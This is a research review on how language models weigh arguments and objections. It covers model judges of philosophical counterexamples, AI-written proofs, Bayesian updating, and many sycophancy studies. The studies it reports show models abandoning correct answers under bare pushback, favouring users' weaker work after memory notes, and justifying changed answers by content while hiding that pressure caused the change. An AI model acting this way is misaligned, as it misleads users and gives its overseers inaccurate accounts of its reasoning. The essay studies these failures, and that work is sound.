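The published counts allow a better comparison than those percentages, which on their own make Opus look like a poor judge. The five philosophers gave 300 verdicts, 96 of "valid" and 204 of "invalid". Opus accepted the counterexample in 84 of the 96 cases (88 percent) and in 96 of the 204 (47 percent), a gap of 40 points and a d′ of about 1.2. It also agreed with individual raters about as well as they agreed with each other (its kappas ran from 0.23 to 0.46, theirs from 0.10 to 0.38). Judged by the philosophers' verdicts, Opus was roughly as discriminating as another philosopher would have been, and considerably more lenient.

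Some of the leniency may come from deference. One counterexample depended on whether children's make-believe with no fixed rules is a game. Four of the five people thought it was not. Opus thought it was, because developmental psychologists and game theorists classify it as one. Chen and colleagues found something similar on Reddit, where replies that combined a claim to expertise or experience with another kind of appeal persuaded models more often than they persuaded people. Opus was also judging its own work, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that recent models preferred their own output to better work by humans.

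Opus had more trouble finding good objections than judging them. Even by its own lenient judgments, 69 percent of the first counterexamples in a chain were valid, but only 17 to 30 percent of the sixth to tenth were. In longer chains that mixed several companies' models, the definitions grew from 11 words to 95 without becoming more accurate after the second round, because the models kept adding exceptions to answer often mistaken objections.

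### Proofs and research proposals

The evidence from mathematics is very different. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant conjectured in the late 1970s. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the conjecture concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. The number of additions and multiplications needed for the determinant grows only polynomially with the size of the grid. The proofs show that the number needed for the permanent grows faster than any polynomial, in every number system except those where adding and subtracting are the same.

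Both proofs come with a version in Lean, a language in which a program checks that every step follows from the axioms or earlier steps. A long proof fails if any step is invalid, so whatever produced these was very good at avoiding invalid arguments.

But some of the success may be due to the checker. If a model suggests ten ways to continue and Lean rejects nine, the surviving step shows that Lean can distinguish valid steps from invalid ones, but it shows less about the model. Lean cannot identify which steps are worth trying, though, and blind guessing would never reach the end of a proof like this. On the same day, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. They wrote that the main ideas came entirely from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and that their own work was to verify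 and clarify them.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better, a judgment for which there is no checker. Ten safety researchers scored 135 proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test keeps 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. Other researchers' scores agreed with that researcher's preference an estimated 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time. The other models did no better than chance, and the lowest agreed about 41 percent of the time.

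With only 92 pairs, guessing would give a score between about 40 and 60 percent in 19 out of 20 attempts, so even Fable 5's result is barely distinguishable from luck, and so is the lowest score. A model that reliably scored below chance would be more interesting, because it would be detecting something about the proposals while giving answers opposite to the experts'.

Baig and colleagues identified two causes of error. Swapping the order of the proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing that question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs it affected. These failures could be masking some ability to judge research, as a test's extra demands can.

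A reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither side had a fair chance, because the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and the models wrote little and could not search the web. Fable 5 did improve with more effort, scoring 48 percent on its lowest effort setting and 60 percent on its highest, but most of the other models did not.

Some of the labels are presumably wrong, even in the final set. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. If each researcher picks the better proposal with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, two of them agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². An agreement rate of 0.77 then makes p about 0.87. A perfect judge would score 87 percent on this test, and a model scoring 60 percent would be right about 64 percent of the time.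 On these assumptions, wrong labels explain only a little of the models' poor performance.

### Whether the ability varies by domain

These results come from different models, and the standard of success changes with the subject, so they don't by themselves show that models can recognise good reasons in mathematics but can do so only moderately well in philosophy and hardly at all when judging research. Such a pattern would be compatible with Coates and Swenson's view that responsiveness comes in degrees.

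The subject made little difference when the standard stayed the same. Chen and colleagues sorted the Reddit posts into claims of fact, claims of value and proposals about policy, and models agreed with people about equally well on all three. Changing the standard can change the results completely, even on the same subject. Like TASTE, *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested judgment about AI research, but it scored models on how well their solutions worked. The model had to design a series of experiments on an open problem, and another program ran them. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the best human experts and needed less than half as much computing as they did to reach the same score.

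The two tests are not perfectly matched, because Opus 5.5 is newer than the models in the TASTE test and could learn from each experiment before designing the next, whereas judges in TASTE saw only a plan. Even so, the contrast suggests that models judge well where something other than opinion settles who is right. One likely reason is that developers can train a model by rewarding every proof that Lean accepts and every experiment that works, but for a research proposal they can usually reward only what somebody liked.

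### Logic, experts and persuasion as standards

All of these results depend on what the researchers counted as a strong argument. The proofs have to be logically valid. The philosophers' verdicts and the safety researchers' scores are expert ratings. So are the peer reviewers' scores that *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attached to 1,099 machine-learning proposals. The deltas on ChangeMyView record whether an argument persuaded someone.

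Logic is the clearest standard for judging arguments, but it applies to the fewest of them and does not measure strength. "17 times 24 is 408, so 17 times 24 is 408" is valid but should convince nobody. The argument about the soft brake pedal gives the driver good reason to go to a garage, even though it is invalid. A model could therefore be excellent at proofs and still misjudge how much a symptom, a witness or a statistic supports a conclusion.

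Experts can judge arguments of that kind, but their agreement is weaker evidence when their judgements are less independent. Safety researchers who trained in the same programmes may share tastes in arguments as well as insight, and a model that learned those tastes would score well without being any better at recognising reasons. Expert ratings are most convincing when the experts can explain them. For example, the philosophers all rejected the definition of a game as something done for fun, and they could explain that a stressed professional who takes no pleasure in poker is still playing a game.

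Persuasion is the least suitable standard for judging whether a model tracks reasons. A delta shows that one person changed their mind, and a false statistic can cause that as easily as a true one. An excellent reply may get no delta because someone else had already made the same point. The models were also, in effect, predicting how a person would react. Levy's objection to the experiment on psychopaths therefore applies here too, because a model could predict perfectly what moves people without detecting whether it should. The small gaps that Chen and colleagues found are thus weak evidence that models cannot recognise reasons, and large gaps would have been weak evidence that they can.

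An argument can be logically valid and still persuade very few readers. In October 2026, OpenAI released proofs of several hundred mathematical results at once, including the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that the proof of the conjecture came with a Lean certificate and that almost nobody had yet understood it. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper "impossible to read" without help from an AI. Lean had accepted every step of the proof, but it would have ranked among the weakest arguments in mathematics that week if strength were measured by how many readers the steps had convinced.

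## Whether language models revise for good objections and hold firm against bad ones

Suppose you are 80 percent sure of your answer to a question with two options, and someone who gets such questions right 60 percent of the time picks the other option. You should become a little less sure, but you should not change your answer. Bayes' rule gives the exact amount:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

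Your old odds are 80 to 20, or 4. The likelihood ratio is the probability of this disagreement if you are right, divided by its probability if you are wrong. If you are right, the other person disagrees only by making a mistake, which happens 40 percent of the time. If you are wrong, they disagree by getting it right, which happens 60 percent of the time. The ratio is 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. Multiplying your old odds by this ratio gives new odds of 8/3, a confidence of 8/11, or about 73 percent.

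A single opposing opinion should therefore reverse your answer to such a question only if the other person's accuracy exceeds your initial confidence. Further opinions count only if they are independent. Four people who are each right 60 percent of the time and disagree with you independently should lower your confidence from 80 to 44 percent, so you should switch. One such person repeating the same objection four times should lower it only to 73 percent.

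If someone would have been just as likely to object whether you were right or wrong, the ratio is 1 and your confidence should not change. This is true of a user who writes "you're wrong" after every answer. Even a good critic's objection should hardly lower confidence in the answer to a simple sum. If the chatbot is 99.9 percent sure that 17 times 24 is 408, and the user is right about disputed sums nine times in ten, the chatbot's confidence should fall only to 99.1 percent.

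*BASIL* (Atwell et al., 2025) treats sycophancy as a departure from Bayesian updating. By that standard, revising a belief too little is as much an error as revising it too much.

### Confidence in a first answer and reactions to disagreement

A transcript normally records only a model's answer, so a reader wouldn't notice its confidence fall from 80 to 73 percent. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by measuring confidence from the probabilities a model assigned to two possible answers. The researchers asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, which of two latitudes belonged to a given city. They then told it what another language model had answered and how often that model was right, from 50 percent of the time (no better than chance) to 100 percent. The other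 model was imaginary, so the researchers could test every question with agreeing, opposing and missing advice at each level of accuracy. They also varied whether Gemma could see its own first answer or only "xx" in its place.

When Gemma was not shown its first answer, it reacted far too strongly to disagreement. After opposing advice from a model with 60 percent accuracy, it usually switched answers unless its confidence had been above about 92 percent. That includes answers held with 80 percent confidence, which by Bayes' rule should have fallen only to 73 percent. Even when the adviser was only guessing, Gemma usually switched if its confidence had been below 77 percent. Across all levels of adviser accuracy, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.6 times as far as it should have, while agreement moved it by about the right amount.

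Opposing advice changed Gemma's answer 39 percent of the time when it could see its first answer, compared with 85 percent when that answer was hidden. Seeing the answer raised its confidence by about 21 percentage points, although the answer contained no new information. In an easier task, where the model had to say which of two numbers was even, the researchers sometimes replaced its first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed these replacements 75 percent of the time but its own correct answers only 9 percent of the time, so it was not simply copying the answer it saw. When the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from a different model, seeing it no longer made Gemma more likely to keep it.

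An ordinary chat involves both tendencies, because the first answer stays in the conversation. For Gemma they nearly cancelled out, leaving its confidence after opposing advice about 9 points too high on average. A model can thus seem well balanced because it makes two large errors of similar size in opposite directions. For GPT-4o the overreaction was stronger, leaving its confidence 25 points too low, and it switched answers 84 percent of the time even with its first answer in view.

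Many experimenters can't see a model's probabilities and have to ask it how sure it is. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues that these reports depend more on the model's commitment to an answer than on whether the answer is right. Updates measured this way may therefore partly reflect the model's commitment to what it has already written.

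### Coherent arguments for wrong answers

Kumaran and colleagues' imaginary adviser gave conclusions without arguments. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) supplied arguments, but only for wrong answers. They had a model write a case for each wrong option in a multiple-choice question, in one, three, five or ten sentences. They then asked the question normally in a new conversation. If the model answered correctly, they showed it one of these arguments, adding only that the reasoning supported another choice. The 2,052 questions covered 57 subjects.

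Models gave up between 17.5 percent (Qwen3.5-35B) and 97.3 percent (Llama 3.1 8B) of their correct answers. GPT-5.1 and Gemma 4 26B each gave up about 23 percent. Because the arguments supported different wrong options, Llama must often have accepted incompatible answers to the same question, depending on which argument it was given.

Yet in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025), 45 people judged that this model, Llama 3.1 8B, changed its opinions in sensible directions and by sensible amounts. They had read transcripts in which another model argued with it about debatable claims. The topics were different, but the two findings may well be compatible. Someone reading one conversation sees an argument followed by a suitable shift, but can't see that an equally bad argument for the opposite view would have worked too.

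Nikeghbal and colleagues also varied the length of the argument, whom they named as its author, and who had actually written it.

- On average, length hardly mattered. Models gave up 48 percent of their correct answers after one sentence and 50 percent after ten. The two smallest Qwen models were an exception, giving up about 10 points more after the longest arguments.
- Telling a model that it had written the argument itself in an earlier session made every model give up more answers, by 7 points on average and 19 points for Qwen3.5-4B. The statement was true, but the argument was the same one the model had faced without it.
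- Which model faced the argument accounted for 77 percent of the variation in these rates, and which model wrote it for only 12 percent.

The effect of naming the model as author fits Kumaran and colleagues' finding that Gemma defended a visible answer only when it took the answer to be its own. In both experiments, models gave extra weight to what they had supposedly produced earlier. This may sometimes be sensible, since earlier output might rest on information the model no longer has, but in these experiments there was no such information.

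The models that changed their answers least often also wrote the most persuasive arguments for false conclusions. For each question, the researchers selected the argument that had changed the answers of the most models. GPT-5.1 wrote about a quarter of these arguments. When shown them, Qwen3.5-9B abandoned 69 percent of its correct answers, compared with its usual 46 percent, while GPT-5.1's rate rose by only about 2 percentage points.

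How often models gave up correct answers also depended on the subject. They gave up 21 percent of them in elementary mathematics and 81 percent on questions about moral disputes. A model can check a sum itself, but it may have little basis for rejecting a fluent argument about ethics.

Some of these reversals may have been reasonable responses to misleading arguments, especially where a model had barely preferred its first answer, but this can't excuse a model that gives up 97 percent of its correct answers. These results can't be used to calculate a discrimination gap, because every argument in the experiment supported a wrong option.

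### Correcting wrong answers and abandoning right ones

Researchers have studied language models' caving to pushback since at least 2023. That year, Sharma and colleagues described sycophancy across several kinds of task, and Laban and colleagues found in their FlipFlop experiment that accuracy fell when users merely questioned models' answers. In 2025, Fanous and colleagues' *SycEval* used one language model to write counterarguments, presented them to three others, and scored the changes in their answers against the correct answers.

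Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, provide the data needed to calculate the gap. They collected multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed, and challenged the first model with the second's answer, sometimes including its reasoning. The first model was right in about half of the cases, and the challenger was right in the rest. They delivered each challenge in six styles, and also tried a version without a user, in which the model saw both answers side by side and had to choose the better one.

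The table gives averages for eight models, with d′ (which allows for readiness to yield) calculated from them.

| How the challenge reached the model | Gave up wrong answers | Gave up right answers | Discrimination gap | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side-by-side comparison, no user | 55.7% | 31.1% | 25 points | 0.64 |
| Formal, with full reasoning | 66.4% | 45.2% | 21 points | 0.54 |
| Formal, with half the reasoning missing | 51.9% | 34.3% | 18 points | 0.45 |
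| Formal, answer only | 31.7% | 16.4% | 15 points | 0.50 |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 64.5% | 42.5% | 22 points | 0.56 |
| Short remark on where the reasoning diverged | 58.8% | 38.1% | 21 points | 0.53 |
| "The answer should be C." | 92.9% | 75.7% | 17 points | 0.77 |

Models abandoned wrong answers more often than right ones under every style of objection, but the gaps were modest overall and models differed widely. GPT-4.1 gave up 49 percent of its wrong answers and 23.5 percent of its right ones when the objection included full reasoning. Llama 3.3 70B gave up 97.8 percent of its wrong answers and 97.5 percent of its right ones when told only that "the answer should be" something else.

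Casual assertion contained no argument, yet it was more persuasive than a full argument. It looks like one of the worst ways to correct a model when measured by the gap, but the best when measured by d′. Apparently it mainly made the models yield far more readily, rather than making them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. That would matter little to a user who knows the right answer, but a mistaken user would get a false answer three times in four.

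The quality of the reasoning also had some effect. Kim and Khashabi had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, score both sides' reasoning out of 25 in 319 of the cases with full reasoning. On average, the challenge's reasoning scored about 1 point higher than the original answer's when the challenge succeeded, and about 2.6 points lower when it failed. Both average differences are small compared with how much individual cases varied, so a challenger with the weaker argument must often have won.

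A model's response to one wording of pushback is also a poor guide to its response to another. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) asked eleven recent models whether the conduct in short first-person stories was morally acceptable, then repeated each conversation with and without a line of pushback. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict more often by 38 percentage points when the user stated the opposite opinion, but by only 5 points when the user expressed doubt. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increase was 13 points after the opposite opinion and 22 after doubt. Across the models, susceptibility to one kind of pushback was almost unrelated to susceptibility to the other.

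Models changed their judgments much more on stories where their own repeated answers were divided, as they should under Bayes' rule. But some also changed their judgments when they had seemed certain. Claude Sonnet 5 judged all 21 times that it was acceptable to clean an open wound by pouring water on it, but called this wrong after one fairly confident remark from the user.

### Knowing the answer without weighing the objection

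The main difficulty in interpreting a discrimination gap is that a model might keep a correct answer because it was already confident, not because the objection was bad. Models are usually more confident when they are right, so they would change wrong answers more readily even if the quality of the objection made no difference.

Suppose a model is 90 percent confident in its correct answers and 60 percent confident in its wrong ones. It treats every objection, whatever its content, as coming from someone who is right 75 percent of the time. An objection therefore divides the model's odds that its answer is correct by 3. Its confidence in a correct answer falls to 75 percent, so it keeps the answer. Its confidence in a wrong answer falls to 33 percent, so it switches. This model would have a discrimination gap of 100 points even though the content of the objections had no effect on its answers.

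Confidence and revision are actually less closely related than this. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) compared cases in which models gave up a correct answer with cases in which they kept one. Initial confidence was lower in the cases where they gave it up only about 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Confidence may therefore explain some of a typical gap, but probably not all of it.

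Kim and Khashabi's results suggest that prior knowledge explains much of why models accept correct challenges more often than mistaken ones. When the formal challenge gave only an answer, with no reasoning to weigh, the gap was already 15 points. Adding the full reasoning made models 35 points more likely to accept a correct challenge and 29 points more likely to accept a mistaken one, so the gap grew only to 21 points. The presence of an argument therefore mattered much more than whether it was right, although some of the mistaken arguments may have been very plausible.

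*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports the opposite result for two very small models. After pushback, they replaced correct answers with wrong ones 42 and 43 percent of the time, but replaced wrong answers with correct ones only 12.5 and 14 percent of the time. Subtracting the first rate from the second gives about −29 points for each model. This understates how well the models distinguish good objections from bad ones, because a model that gives up a wrong answer may replace it with another wrong one. To correct itself, it has to find the right answer on its own, which again depends on what it knows.

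Huang and Zhang's arithmetic questions show that a model can gain the knowledge it needs to judge its answer after an objection as well as before it. Six models tracked two counters through many rounds of a short program, then said whether one of the counters had passed a given number. Although the pushback contained no reasons, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 percentage points when the user stated the opposite view and by 65 when the user gently questioned the answer. It did this by redoing the calculation. Visible calculation appeared in 15 percent of its replies with no pushback and in 70 to 91 percent under most of the polite challenges, and the great majority of the recalculated answers were correct.

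This is an excellent way to respond to a bare complaint about a sum, and the chatbot that gave up 408 should have done the same. But it doesn't show that Sonnet 4.6 can tell a good objection from a bad one, since the user gave it nothing to assess. Claude Haiku 4.5 did much worse. When the user stated the opposite view, Haiku gave up right answers about 16 points more often than wrong ones. In one conversation, it had correctly followed the counters through 54 rounds. After the user disagreed, it said it was recalculating, but it showed no calculation and gave a new, wrong value.

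Asking a model why it changed its answer does not solve the problem. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* reports that some models gave up correct answers when nobody in particular was disagreeing with them. The models justified the new answer by its content in 95 percent of these cases and mentioned having been asked to reconsider in only 1.4 percent. Kim and Khashabi similarly found that newer models, unlike older ones, seldom apologise and instead rework their original reasoning to fit what the user said.

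### Separating knowledge from weighing

A better test would keep the question, the first answer and the objection's conclusion fixed, and change only the reason given for that conclusion. It would also use invented facts, so that nothing the model learned in training could settle the answer.

For example, an evaluator might tell a model that the imaginary town of Orvale requires vans to have a brake test every two years, or every year if they carry passengers. Ines delivers parcels in her van. The model answers that she needs a test every two years, and the user objects that it should be every year. In one version, the user explains that Ines started carrying passengers in March, and in the other, that she painted the van in March. A model that revises after both objections is caving, and one that revises after neither is stubborn. A model that revises only after the objection about passengers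 must have used something in that objection.

The model could still have picked up on the word "passengers" without working out why passengers matter. The evaluator can check this by changing the rule so that newly painted vans need annual tests and passengers make no difference. The objection about paint is then the good one, and a model that follows reasons should revise its answer for that objection and hold firm against the one about passengers.

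Some conversations should contain only a request to answer again, with no objection, because models sometimes change their answers without any pressure. Huang and Zhang found that Haiku 4.5 did so in up to about a quarter of long counter-tracking problems. The evaluator could also vary how reliable the user's information is, from a neighbour's guess to the town's register, and compare the model's change in confidence with the change Bayes' rule implies.

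Kumaran and colleagues' experiment meets several of these requirements. They asked Gemma the same questions with advice of different accuracy, so differences in its knowledge can't explain why it switched more often when the opposing adviser was more accurate. Gemma was therefore sensitive to the strength of a reason, and its errors were mainly of degree, since it overreacted to nearly all opposing advice. However, the researchers stated the adviser's accuracy as a percentage. Users in ordinary conversations rarely say how reliable they are, so a model has to judge their arguments for itself.

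Huang and Zhang came closer to testing that kind of judgment. They replaced Sonnet 4.6's own answers to 21 counter problems with prepared calculations, some correct and others with an error in one round. When the user objected without giving a reason, the model abandoned the faulty calculations in 57 percent of cases under one wording and 38 percent under another, but abandoned the correct ones in only 6 and 4 percent. The correct and faulty calculations looked much the same, so the model must have detected some of the errors. But it was considerably more willing to give up a wrong answer that came without any working, which shows that even a faulty calculation protected its conclusion. In a further set of problems, the researchers could not confirm that a correct calculation protected a correct answer.

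Knowledge and weighing are hard to separate completely in arithmetic, because you find a faulty step by redoing it. A case like Ines's van separates them better, because the objection contains information that the model could not have worked out itself.

### Stubbornness and training against caving

Models also reject good corrections. Even when Kim and Khashabi gave them complete, correct reasoning, the eight models kept a third of their wrong answers on average, and GPT-4.1 kept half. Models can also remain overconfident throughout a debate. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had models argue against each other over several rounds and estimate their chances of winning. Only one side can win, so when both report high confidence, at least one must be overconfident.

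A model that resists correction can also give up correct answers. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) found that telling GPT-5.2 only that it had made a mistake did little to correct its errors, but the same kind of prompt led it to give up 4 of 20 correct answers. Criticism of its reasoning, with no hint that the answer was wrong, led it to give up none. Such criticism also helped most with the models that had resisted bare correction. This is some of the better evidence that the content of an objection can affect a model's response, although 20 answers is a small sample.

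Developers might try to stop models from caving by training them to resist pressure. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested the side effects of such training on four small open models. When a model's first answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one and asked whether the model was sure. When the first answer was wrong, the researchers supplied a reference note supporting the right one. Before any extra training, the average results were as follows.

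| Model | Corrected wrong answers after evidence | Gave up right answers under pressure | Discrimination gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 53.7% | 17.1% | 37 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 59.8% | 49.9% | 10 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.7% | 70.5% | −10 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.1% | 73.6% | −10 points |

The prior-knowledge objection also applies to these gaps, since the evidence and the pressure concerned different questions. But that problem would normally make a gap look larger, so the negative figures are especially bad. The two Llama models were more easily moved by a user's unsupported suggestion than by a relevant passage.

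All four models accepted the evidence less often when the researchers presented the same note as the user's own opinion. Gemma's correction rate fell from 60 to 45 percent. Some of this caution is reasonable, because a reference note is usually more reliable than a user's recollection. But it is odd that the models discounted a user's evidence, given that they often accepted a user's bare guess.

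Ma and colleagues then trained the models on pairs of replies, rewarding the reply that kept a correct answer under pressure. On a set of fact-checking questions, this made Llama 3.1 give up its right answers less often, by 33 points. But it also made the model correct its wrong answers less often when given evidence, by 54 points, so its discrimination gap became about 21 points worse.

The researchers think this happens partly because the two kinds of revision use many of the same neurons. On one set of questions, they identified the 50 neurons that contributed most to each kind, and between 32 and 45 were on both lists, depending on the model. Training that weakens one kind of revision is therefore likely to weaken the other.

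The trade-off is common but not inevitable. On questions about little-known people and things, the same training made Llama 3.1 both less likely to cave and more likely to accept evidence, widening its gap by about 50 points. In several cases, training on both goals together also worked better than training on either alone. Qwen3, which started with the widest gap, benefited least from training to resist pressure and afterward gave up more of its right answers than before on all four sets of questions.

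## Whether failures show a missing capacity or an unused one

At least three explanations are possible when a chatbot gives up the answer 408 because a user wrote "you're wrong". It may be unable to tell that the objection is worthless. It may be able to tell but not use that ability, as the driver with the soft brakes did not use her memory. Or it may be responding to something else, such as what will please the user or earn a high score. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) lists similar causes of agreement, including uncertainty, deference to authority and strategic compliance, and points out that a single sycophancy score does not show which one caused the agreement.

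The explanations predict different things.

| Explanation | If we ask the model to judge the objection | If we change only what wins approval | On the capacity reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing ability | It does no better | Its answer stays the same | Not careless |
| Unused ability | It recognises that the objection is bad | Its answer stays the same | Careless, if it could have used the ability in that conversation |
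| Another aim | It may well recognise that the objection is bad | Its answer changes | Depends on whether it could have responded to the truth instead |

More than one of these explanations can be true of the same model. A pull towards approval might explain why an ability goes unused, and a model might have the ability for some questions but not others. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) found that models rarely conceded claims they could easily check, but tended to follow the user when checking took a lot of effort and they had no verified answer of their own. A model that defers on an obscure medical question may therefore not know the right answer, but that explanation is much less plausible when it defers on 17 times 24.

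### Catching an error when asked to look for it

If a model has an ability but doesn't use it, it should catch an error when asked to check and miss the same error in ordinary use. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested this with false statements taken from exam questions in five languages. Seven models received each statement in three kinds of request. One asked whether the statement was true, one came from a student preparing for an exam who wanted related search terms, and one came from a professor who wanted academic papers about it.

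Most of the models objected to the false statements less often when the student or professor mentioned them than when asked about them directly, although two Qwen models showed little difference. Models objected in 65 percent of replies, averaged over all the student's and professor's requests. They also objected less when the user attributed the statement to a textbook rather than a friend.

A student who is about to learn a false statement for an exam would want to know that it is false, and a good librarian who noticed the mistake would mention it. This weakens the defence that nobody had asked the models to check anything, although a librarian asked for books about a mistaken theory might reasonably just fetch them.

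The researchers then made the models begin their replies with "Wait a minute". The phrase contains no information about the statement, but it made models object more often. In English, some models objected as often as they did when asked to verify the statement. Hart thought we could learn what a person was able to do from how they respond to instruction, and this is a very slight instruction. But some of the additional objections were to true statements, so part of the increase came from a greater tendency to object whether or not the statement was false.

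The Qwen models may have needed less help because they already pause to check their reasoning. More than 95 percent of their reasoning traces contained the word "wait", compared with under 3 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. If that is the explanation, Gemini can check a statement but seldom does so on its own, which is a common kind of carelessness in people.

### What an irrelevant note does to a model's judgment

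Some chatbots keep notes between conversations. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) tested whether notes that models wrote after harmless conversations affected how they assessed unrelated work. In some of these conversations, a user described a painful event, such as losing a pet, and asked for kindness rather than advice. The model later gave feedback on the user's arguments, which contained fallacies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 26.2 percent of the fallacies with such a note and 21.0 percent without one. Claude Fable 5 missed 24.2 percent with a note and 18.7 percent without one. Three of the five models tested missed significantly more with notes.

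A note about a dead pet has no bearing on whether an argument is fallacious. So out of every hundred fallacies, Fable 5 missed at least five or six with the notes that it was able to catch. These misses are good candidates for cases where it had the ability but didn't use it. But it missed nearly nineteen in every hundred without any note, and the experiment doesn't explain those.

The notes may also have changed what the models reported more than what they noticed. About half of the notes contained an explicit rule for evaluating the user's work, and a model following such a rule might see the fallacy but not mention it. In line with this, when the models had to assign one of four grades to flawed olympiad proofs instead of writing feedback, the notes made only two of the five more generous. But when the models had to choose the better of two poems, all five chose the user's weaker poem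 more often with the notes, by 26 to 35 percentage points.

Notes did more harm when they came from conversations in which users complained that uncritical feedback had let them down, for instance by leaving errors in a report. Without notes, none of the five models reported flaws in more than 4 percent of a set of sound arguments. With these notes, Fable 5 reported flaws in 54 percent and Sonnet 5 in 64 percent.

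We can compare the share of fallacies a model catches with the share of sound arguments it wrongly faults, much as the discrimination gap compares revisions after good and bad objections. Without notes, Fable 5 caught 81 percent of the fallacies and faulted at most 4 percent of the sound arguments, a difference of at least 77 points. With the notes calling for criticism, the difference would have been at most 46 points even if Fable 5 had caught every fallacy. Fable 5 can evidently tell sound arguments from fallacies much better than it does after reading a note about someone's report.

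### Signals inside the network

Researchers have also looked inside models for signs that they register an error they go on to accept. A language model processes text in a series of layers. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) used a common method that applies the model's final step to the intermediate result at each layer, to see which answer scores highest at that point.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) contrasts two accounts of sycophancy. On the "blind agreement" account, the model doesn't distinguish a user's false beliefs from true ones. On the "registered-but-overridden" account, the model registers the error, but something later in the network produces agreement.

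To test whether the capacity is missing or unused, Pandey studied attention heads, small components that carry information from one part of a text to another, in twelve open models. Pandey first looked for the heads whose output differed most between true and false statements, then used different facts to find the heads whose output differed most between prompts in which the user's opinion was correct and those in which it was mistaken. In the typical model, about two-thirds of the heads found in one search were also found in the other. Pandey concludes that the models register the user's error.

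In Gemma-2-2B, the smallest of the three Google models in the study, silencing the shared heads raised the rate of agreement with false beliefs from 28 to 81 percent. The heads' signal therefore normally prevents agreement in about half of all cases, so it looks like an ability the model often uses and sometimes fails to use. Silencing the heads did not reduce the model's accuracy in judging isolated statements, which went from 69 to 70 percent, so they can't be the only place where the model recognises falsehoods. They seem to apply that recognition to what the model says to a user, which is closer to reactivity than to receptivity.

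Pandey's comparison is limited because it averages over all the prompts. Gemma disagreed with most of the mistaken users, so the average could show a strong signal even if the signal was weak when Gemma agreed with them.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, examined those occasions. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly by itself and incorrectly after a user stated a wrong opinion. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the opinion began to influence the result around layer 12, but no answer pulled ahead until after layer 16, when the user's did. The right answer never led at any layer. The opinion thus seems to affect which answer the model looks up, so there may be no correct answer to override. The driver's lapse was similar, since she never thought of the brakes.

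When Chen and colleagues switched off a few of the early heads that carried the user's opinion, most of the model's agreement with the user disappeared, while its accuracy on the plain questions barely changed. Switching off part of a network cannot add knowledge of chemistry, so the model already had the knowledge it needed.

When the user only asked "Are you sure?", the model used a largely different set of heads. Several of them carried information about the correct answer and apparently used it to suppress that answer, which is much closer to Pandey's account. But the model had answered all these questions correctly the first time, so the heads may have carried information about its previous answer, whether or not that answer was right.

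*Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) reports that a model's internal activity also predicts how far it is leaning towards the user's wrong answer as it reasons. In the best case, this activity accounted for 74 percent of the variation in this lean. The lean could be measurable even if nothing in the network registers it as a mistake, so this result fits all three explanations.

### Whether light training reveals a capacity or creates one

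If a little training stops a model from caving, the model may have had the capacity all along. Pandey trained two small models on 1,000 pairs of replies to trivia questions, favouring replies that did not agree with errors. Mistral-7B's rate of agreement with false beliefs fell from 28 to 2 percent, and Gemma-2-2B's fell by nearly half. The internal signal for falsehood hardly changed in either model. Meta's update of its 70-billion-parameter model from Llama 3.1 to 3.3 reduced agreement from 39 to 3.5 percent, again leaving most of the shared heads in place. Pandey also found the same overlap, though smaller, in a model with no post-training.

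The training probably did not create the ability to detect errors, because the signal was there before training and a thousand trivia questions could hardly supply the facts needed for other questions.

But that doesn't settle what the model could do before the training. A swimmer may have the strength for butterfly but be unable to swim it until she has had two hours of coaching. Similarly, a model might detect errors and know how to disagree, but have no working connection between the two until it is trained. "Wait a minute" is better evidence of an unused capacity because it doesn't change the model's weights.

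It is also unclear whether the training made models better at telling good corrections from mistaken ones. Pandey measured how often models agreed with mistaken users, but not how often they accepted good corrections. Ma and colleagues found in experiments that training a model not to cave can make it worse at accepting them.

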